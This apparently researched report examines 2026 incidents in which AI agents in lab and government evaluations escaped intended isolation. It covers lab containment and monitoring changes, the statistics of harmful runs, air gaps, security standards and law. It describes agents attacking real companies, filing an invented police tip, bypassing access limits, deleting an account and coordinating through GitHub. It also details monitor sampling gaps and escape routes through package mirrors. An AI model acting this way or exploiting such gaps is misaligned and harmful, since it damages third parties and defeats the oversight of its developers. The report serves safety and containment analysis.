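The sandbox worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's other systems. But isolating the runs from one another inside AISI's network had little effect, because the agents could still communicate through the public internet. One left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

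AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders. It had thought models with safety training did not need such instructions. Its cyber tests, which were the most likely to involve attacks, were also its only evaluations without detailed network controls. AISI is now adding these controls and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

Anthropic found milder cases in its own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

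- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and their real-world impact minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police.

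Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for all its internal evaluations. This is stronger than a better prompt because it does not depend on the model following instructions, but it also makes some tests less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes the cut-off as applying only to evaluations, although some of the behaviour came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

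### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's own behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Its models had received false information about the internet and an instruction to hack something, so they could reasonably have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Huo (2026) similarly called the Meta case "basically human error" on American public radio, and Irregular said the attacks on the real domain showed nothing notable about any model's behaviour.

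By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both operational security and the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning. In September, it wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had said. After a longer investigation, it stood by its findings that the models had been reckless and had engaged in motivated reasoning.

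Some of the evidence for motivated reasoning came from showing Mythos 5's observations to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. Those copies judged 79% of the observations to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but did not do so while pursuing its task.

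Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with selected details changed.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
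| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the internet was real | No significant change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Research model | Offered a way to quit a broken task without penalty | Always quit within four steps of losing its target |

Some of these results support the operational explanation. A clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7, and the research model would have quit if it could have. But instructions quickly lost their effect. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A rule given once at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more may therefore have little effect by the end.

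In July, Anthropic reported that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behaved better. Anthropic's replays also weaken that evidence, because when it replayed that moment, the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. Google likewise cites the fact that Gemini stopped, and does not consider its incidents a case of misalignment. Without similar replays, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini would usually have stopped or just happened to on those occasions.

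Training may explain some of the difference between models. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. In simulated exercises whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the environment was fake, as some models said.

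A sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, however badly the models reasoned. But the open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 deleted an account at a company it knew was real. Operational error explains even less in AISI's case, where the internet connection was intentional and nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes some of the behaviour to faulty prompts that led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, but some agents with all the information they needed behaved the same way.

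### How rare are such events?

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run independently had that chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in 100,000 would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^100,000 ≈ 0.986, or 98.6%

The expected number of harmful runs would be about four.

The calculation is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same flawed challenge and attacked the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to about one in 47,000, but no average describes the risk well when it is concentrated in a few faulty exercises. If the laboratory had run the flawed challenge 1,000 times, for example, the four harmful runs would give a rate of one in 250, and another 500 runs would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one more harmful run. Running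 100,000 exercises on a properly sealed network would carry far less risk.

The rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs in Anthropic's first review | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Harmful runs including the January incident | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs with out-of-scope actions at AISI | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |

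Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, though they describe almost the same events. The larger search included a lot of work in which a model had no reason to attack anything. AISI's rate is much higher partly because every agent had internet access and because AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. If only a tenth of them had a live connection, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350. Run length also matters. Anthropic's harmful runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, and Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions. A rate based mostly on shorter runs would underestimate the danger of longer ones.

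The six runs also include only those in which the model caused harm. They leave out runs in which the model was online but never detected the connection, or detected it and did nothing, even though isolation had failed just as completely. The number of runs with an unintended internet connection is more useful for judging isolation, and a laboratory can measure it without waiting for a model to misuse the connection.

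## What do the laboratories separate now, and what does it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened the isolation of their research environments in 2026 and have published a good deal about how they did it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Anthropic's clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and the company is testing how much fully disconnected networks would slow its work. Most other large developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether their practice is better or worse.

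### What the companies have disclosed

The table gives each company's public statements about its own systems. Blanks mark points on which little or nothing seems to be public.

| Company and date | Compute | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Kubernetes clusters on Azure; gVisor for some higher-risk tasks | Default block on outgoing traffic, with a short allowlist | Expiring access to model weights, with several approvers |
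| OpenAI, July–October 2026 | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code | Two independent layers of isolation; no internet access in frontier training | Fewer standing privileges; no shared mirror credential for new workloads |
| Anthropic, April–August 2026 | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk cyber tests | Default block on outgoing traffic from clusters; cyber evaluations offline by default, with possible exceptions | Fewer accounts with standing access; identity checks between internal services |
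| Google DeepMind | | | |
| Meta, January 2022 | A dedicated research cluster, since superseded | No direct internet connection; incoming traffic only from production data centres | |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Secured workstations for production staff | No email or web browsing from the production environment | Separate production accounts with hardware tokens |
| xAI | | | |
| Alibaba, 2025 | Sandboxes for training agents | Separate rules for each sandbox, plus a cloud firewall | |
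| DeepSeek, 2026 | Small virtual machines, or containers inside larger ones | | |
| Tencent, 2026 | gVisor sandboxes, millions a day | | |

The rows are not equally relevant. Microsoft's describes how it protects production systems in general, and Meta's predates models that run their own commands.

Google DeepMind has said more about monitoring its agents than about confining them. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), an internal prototype had reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact and passed suspicious ones to people. Most of what it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or tried too hard to fulfil it. The company proposes about 15 kinds of protection in its plan.

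A company that publishes more also reveals more faults, so it can look worse than one that publishes nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming but ended up with a moderately better opinion of the company, assuming it had not left out the worst.

### OpenAI before and after July 2026

OpenAI was already blocking outgoing traffic by default in June 2024, two years before its agents got out through the package mirror. The design was mainly meant to keep people from stealing model weights. It let researchers' jobs contact approved services, and OpenAI seems to have assumed that those services would stay under its control.

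Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

The rules it announced on 18 August require stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes. They also cover software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a grader that opens a file the model made. The agents had broken into Hugging Face in a similar way, by uploading data that a server then processed.

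The August technical report describes the two network layers as independent sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the whole cluster, so a single mistake or flaw should not open a network route. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, except through a cached service for the specific tasks that need it. Other research jobs can fetch live pages through that service only if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, and it has added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

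Much of this was unfinished in August. OpenAI wrote that it was "narrowing or removing" outgoing access and had "started implementing" the new requirements. It applied the strictest requirements to cyber research and to Astra, a model then in development that it thought might have critical hacking ability.

The October announcement went further. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) presents the ban as a response to a series of incidents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and it reports findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The stronger design therefore still had weaknesses when testing began, and OpenAI was right not to rely on any single layer.

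### Anthropic since April 2026

Anthropic started earlier, in early April, when its security team began a company-wide hardening effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gives three reasons: its Mythos model had become valuable enough for a well-resourced attacker to try to steal, its staff were running many more autonomous agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

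The company set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that some had previously allowed it. It also retired shared internal services and required the remaining services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These two changes address the weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited that summer, when access to one shared service gave them access to much else.

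The effort largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic concedes that it had relied mostly on a single defence for evaluations, the configuration of the test environment, which failed in the incidents it disclosed in July. It has since moved its own high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

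Anthropic's August risk report lists ten controls that protect model weights, including approval by two people, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which. The controls are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic believes no other frontier developer can stop those attackers either.

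Anthropic's original design for Cowork allowed no exceptions because many Cowork users cannot judge a command well enough to approve it. An unattended evaluation has no user to ask, so it also needs a boundary that does not depend on approvals.

### How much do the monitors see?

Both companies now monitor their research more closely, partly because they expect some boundaries to fail. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are more expensive to run and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation, and since 7 August has also required it for all other tool use by Astra.

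OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. The whole process could therefore take an hour. On 19 July, the agents took only 36 minutes to go from controlling the machine running the mirror to creating a privileged pod in the cluster. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond, but this would help only if the deadline for responding is short.

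Anthropic's monitoring in mid-2026 was much patchier. It ran two monitors, one that read only the model's output and one that also read the prompt. The site ai.rud.is gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors examined.

| Traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
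| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The difference between 25% and 0.2% matters a great deal for a short attack. Suppose a break-in takes 50 requests and the monitor selects requests at random. At 0.2%, the chance that it examines at least one of them is

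1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

A monitor that samples 25% of traffic is almost certain to examine at least part of the attack, although it still has to recognise it. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the kind of traffic the company sampled at 0.2%.

By 31 August, Anthropic had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It had also added the classifier that blocks attempted escapes during evaluations, and a version for reinforcement learning. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for threats from people or models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls this an "eyes on everything" state, so Anthropic evidently does not consider its present coverage complete.

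### Delay, staff and computing power

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the model's behaviour. Many workloads involving Astra or cyber research were also waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary figure.

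On 23 October, nine weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. Not all such work had necessarily stopped for the full nine weeks, because some Astra training already met the new rules in August.

Better isolation was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before it trained them at a larger scale, and it was worried about Astra's hacking ability. The company insisted that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

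Monitoring uses compute continuously. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference is the computation a model does to produce its answers. If a laboratory uses 1,000 GPUs to run monitored agents, it needs the equivalent of another 200 to monitor them, which is a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring would take a smaller share of a whole training budget, because training also uses compute to update the weights, and the estimate doesn't cover that. OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

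Staff time was the largest burden Anthropic disclosed. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training work and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two and a half months on this work, the total was about 30 person-years, only part of which went into separation.

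Anthropic also froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic did this to improve training, but it also matters for isolation, because a model that learns to cheat is more likely to try to get past the barriers that isolate it.

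After its July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting review at the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, gives Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, but they are somewhat at odds with that position.

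Government testers also lost time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked people online in July. On 1 October, about two months later, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work that week. Several of its teams had worked on the security changes with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

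Most of these costs were temporary. None of these figures measures how much the rules slow ordinary research once they are in place, which a laboratory would also want to know when deciding whether to adopt similar ones.

### Should the most capable models be cut off from every network?

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Air-gapped machines have no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers of advanced cyber models should "definitely" consider an air gap.

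The summer's incidents largely support them. In every break-in at an outside company, the agents used a network connection that the laboratory had left open by mistake, provided on purpose or overlooked in a package mirror. An air gap would have stopped all of these break-ins without relying on correct settings or flawless software.

Disconnecting the cluster would not have stopped everything that went wrong. Agents could still leave notes for one another, steal keys from a shared mirror and take over the cluster. Anthropic's recommended sandbox keeps one connection open to reach the model. If a laboratory removes that connection, it has to bring the model's weights into the same closed network as the code it trusts least, then build another boundary between the two.

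Blocking internet access is less drastic, because the machines can stay connected to the laboratory's other systems. They can still get the model's answers and approved packages, but the laboratory has more routes to defend.

The main objection to sealed tests is that they are less realistic, which is why AISI had connected its agents to the internet. A model might perform poorly only because it lacks a real attacker's tools, and a laboratory could then underestimate the danger and release it with too few safeguards. This concern is serious for tests that depend on current information or unfamiliar websites, but weaker for a test like ExploitGym, in which the agent already has the program and must exploit a specified flaw in it.

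Research also needs packages and data, and a stored copy contains only what somebody thought to include. Cutting the connection can also make agents more likely to attack the boundary. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A laboratory that disconnects its environments therefore has to rewrite or remove the tasks that assumed a connection. Otherwise it may create thousands of impossible tasks and, in training, reward the agents that escape from them.

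Anthropic's view has shifted somewhat since May, when it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible before powerful AI arrived. It then postponed the first phase of its isolated-network project from May to September because it expected more safety benefit from general hardening. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity, though Anthropic has given no figure for the loss. Little went into the physical security that a real air gap would need.

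OpenAI relies on alignment and monitoring as well as containment. In its technical report, it warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and its October tests partly support that warning. Better models will presumably find flaws that today's models miss. Anthropic adds that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took a dangerous action.

Containment also has a practical limit, because a model becomes useful only once people let it do real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, calls for sandboxes during research, then for alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model internally. An agent that maintains a company's code needs access to that code, and once it has that access, an air gap around its training environment offers no protection.

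But alignment and monitoring also fail some of the time. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. In a test where attackers hid malicious instructions in a task's material, they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they had 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic concludes that protection in the model itself will never be fully effective and cannot be the only defense.

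These positions are easier to reconcile than the argument about air gaps suggests, because a laboratory can keep cyber evaluations of its most capable models off the internet, monitor them and work on alignment at the same time. The disagreement is over whether to remove all network access as well, and it will be hard to settle until someone publishes what that would cost.

### Does separation create a zone with weaker safeguards?

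A laboratory that treats research as separate from production may apply lower standards to it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The models used in research are often newer and more capable than the ones customers use, so on this view the strongest safeguards apply to the weaker models.

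OpenAI concedes the factual part of this objection, acknowledging in its technical report that training and evaluation often lack the safety classifiers and other safeguards used in its products.

The laboratories reply that research needs different protection, because classifiers would interfere with tests of hacking ability and a model in the middle of training may not yet have had its safety training. OpenAI therefore argues that research must rely on secure sandboxes and strong isolation for safety instead, and it has added monitoring to them. This is reasonable as long as the sandboxes are stronger than the ones used for safer models, but in the first half of 2026 they were not strong enough.

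The reply also covers only safeguards that a laboratory has switched off on purpose. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's outside contractors. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting companies, exchanged about 133 million messages with the models over those eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic had not noticed the gap. It later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

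One setting had turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged. A test may need to turn off blocking, but it rarely needs to turn off the record too. With separate settings, the missing blocks could have shown up in the logs within days.

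## Who checks that the boundary holds?

The laboratories mostly check the boundary themselves, along with the companies they hire to run tests. Outside investigators get access by invitation. Security standards call for companies to separate testing from production, but they were written with ordinary software in mind, and the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require this separation for research.

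### Looking for a way out

The simplest check is to start a workload with the same software, credentials and network settings as a real run and have it try to contact an internet server that the laboratory controls. If the message arrives, the environment is open to the internet. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This check would probably have caught Irregular's open connection.

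One failed connection is weak evidence that a sandbox is cut off from the internet. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes a sandbox run by Frontier, a company that sells model evaluations. The sandbox's allowlist, intended for package maintenance, blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable. An engineer who tried to open a news site from it would have thought the sandbox was offline.

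A laboratory can instead write a rule, such as "no test workload can reach the internet by any path", and have software check it continuously. The software reads the current network settings and permissions, then searches for every chain of connections from a test workload to the internet. In the earlier example of a container and a package mirror, the software would still report four routes after the laboratory cut the direct one.

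OpenAI's environment would have failed this rule on 6 July 2026, when its rebuilt package mirror still gave test containers a path to the internet.

A path search finds only connections that appear in the records it searches, so the laboratory also needs to attempt live connections across the boundary through each shared service. It should occasionally open a route on purpose to confirm that the test detects it, because a test that has never detected a route may be broken.

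Any change to a firewall rule, permission or shared service can open a new path across the boundary, so the pipeline that applies these changes should run the tests first and reject any change that fails. Regular retesting is necessary even when nothing inside the boundary has changed. Irregular points out that new domains appear constantly, so a fictional company name that was unused when engineers chose it may later belong to a real business.

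Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test attack its own sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no internet access. Ideally, it also sits inside a second sandbox. Evaluators use the same model because a weaker one may miss a flaw that the tested model would find. OpenAI has tested its new boundaries in a similar way, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists regular automated security testing among the company's next steps.

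Evaluators should also confirm that each challenge can be solved. *Configuration Validation*, a guide to AISI's Inspect Cyber tool, describes how to automate this with a script that submits the known solution. Anything short of a perfect score suggests a fault. A change in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, once made many evaluations impossible to solve.

### What a passed test is worth

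A failed test proves that a route exists. A pass shows only that the routes somebody tried were closed at the time.

Suppose a model makes 300 supervised attempts to escape and fails every time. Its chance of success could still be about 1% per attempt, because a model with that chance would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If each run had a 1% chance of an escape, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes. Ruling out rare escapes this way takes far more runs than most evaluators could supervise.

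The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble real runs. Anthropic's harmful runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a one-hour escape test would reveal little about them. A weak sandbox can also look strong if testers put little effort into getting the model to escape. OpenAI warns that, in evaluations generally, claims about a model's capability are only as strong as the effort made to elicit it.

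Tests also miss situations that nobody has imagined. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. It has since added one. It also tested its newer defences on the incidents and found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built those monitors after learning what the incidents looked like, so they may miss a different kind of incident.

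### Who is responsible for somebody else's sandbox?

Anthropic's practices apply to every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The evaluator owns the environment, so it has to seal the sandbox, probe it and check the challenges. It also has to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

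Every prompt must state that scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

Anthropic owns the model, so it shares the decision about whether an evaluation may use the internet. The decision depends on whether the two organisations can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

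This leaves most of the work to the evaluator. Anthropic's *Security model* divides the work more explicitly for customers who host their own agent sandboxes. Anthropic secures its work queues and the isolation between tenants, while the customer hardens the sandbox and controls its outgoing traffic. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox image. That may be reasonable for a customer using a model with its safeguards on, but an evaluator's mistake can harm a company that never agreed to the arrangement.

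The published practices also do not require evaluators to send Anthropic proof that a sandbox is sealed. Irregular plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which should reduce misunderstandings. Because the laboratory controls access to the model, it could add a stronger check by running its own connection test from inside the evaluator's sandbox and refusing to serve the model until the test passes.

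### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used security scale for AI laboratories comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of protection for model weights. The lowest, SL1, is meant to stop amateurs.

| Level | Meant to stop | Isolation of the weights | Insiders | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | A limited number of monitored systems | Not covered | |
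| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders | Dedicated devices, with software that makes copying harder | A programme to detect insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on output | A stronger programme, with occasional integrity tests of staff | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Supervised access for everyone | 8 |

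Testing becomes more demanding too. At SL3, an elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code. At SL4, the organisation also makes automated and manual attempts to steal its own weights.

RAND describes the levels as a rough tool, and its experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

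RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of model weights. A laboratory could therefore score well while its agents attacked other companies without taking any weights. The summer's incidents were mostly outside what RAND set out to measure.

### The work on SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force has more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and chip providers.

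The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), proposes an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models. Weight enclaves inside the network hold the models and any system that needs direct access to them. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and staff may not program there interactively.

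Experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined machines with few privileges. This separates a model from the untrusted code it writes, which an air gap alone would not do.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them out would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The same limit would barely slow a malicious command sent by an agent, which might be only a few kilobytes, so the design relies on the air gap and the confined machines to stop such commands.

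The design also requires each enclave to fit in one building and larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also want staff to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it for attacks on AI systems, but concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

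The draft sets five grades of vetting and monitoring for insiders. Only people with the highest grade may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft describes misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat but has no measures specifically for them, although many of the measures against spies would also help. It appeared before that summer's incidents, and a later version is likely to address misaligned models more directly.

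Other organisations are working on parts of the same problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design that RAND believes companies could build with proven technology. That view is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 assessment, but the design is for centres that run finished models, where software changes far less often than on a research cluster. NIST's workshop on data-centre security (2026) included talks on both the SL5 draft and a standard for SL3.

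### What the general standards ask

Three general security standards ask companies to keep testing apart from production.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard against which companies can be certified, includes a control for separating and securing development, test and production environments. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so a certificate alone does not prove that its research systems are separate from its production systems.

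NIST SP 800-53 calls for changes to be analysed in a separate test environment before they reach an operational system, so that tests don't disrupt operations and live information doesn't leak into tests. Other controls cover isolating components with different functions, preventing data from being taken out, and regularly testing that prevention. A separate NIST framework for software developers, summarised in *PO.5*, gives network segmentation as one way to separate development environments from one another and from production.

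PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires access controls between test and production environments and generally forbids real card numbers in testing. It also has the strictest requirements for proving that the separation works. A company that uses segmentation to keep card data apart from its other systems must have testers try to cross the boundary at least once a year and after any change to the segmentation. A research cluster with no route to the card data can be badly exposed to the internet without breaking this rule.

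All three standards address malicious software, but none was written for a company's own product trying to escape its test environment. NIST comes closest, with a control for "detonation chambers", isolated environments in which defenders open suspicious files to see what they do. Defenders can cut such a file off from everything, but an AI agent needs tools, packages and many hours to do useful work. PCI's testers look for ways into the card systems and have no duty to check whether a test machine could attack another company.

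Standards bodies have begun to adapt. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was open for public comment until 25 September. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards until a dedicated AI standard exists. It warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that companies may hesitate to contain an intrusion because idle computing time is expensive.

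### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

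| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Security goals must cover them; recommended measures include background checks and sandboxes around models | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties | Modelled on California's |
| Models used only internally | Uncertain for models that never reach the market | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries | Modelled on California's |
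| Incident reports | Within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Research separate from production | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The EU rules may miss the models most likely to cause trouble in research. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, but this is less useful for a model that never reaches the market, such as the prototype behind most of OpenAI's July incident.

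California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the 2026 break-ins, so a developer could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report them.

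These laws mostly require companies to write down their practices and follow them. That gives regulators something to enforce, but a company can comply by following a weak plan.

### Should independent investigation be compulsory?

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask whether the agents deceived people, whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training caused the behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain a model to see whether the behaviour disappears.

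METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to it. Some critics of its review of OpenAI want a law requiring companies to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

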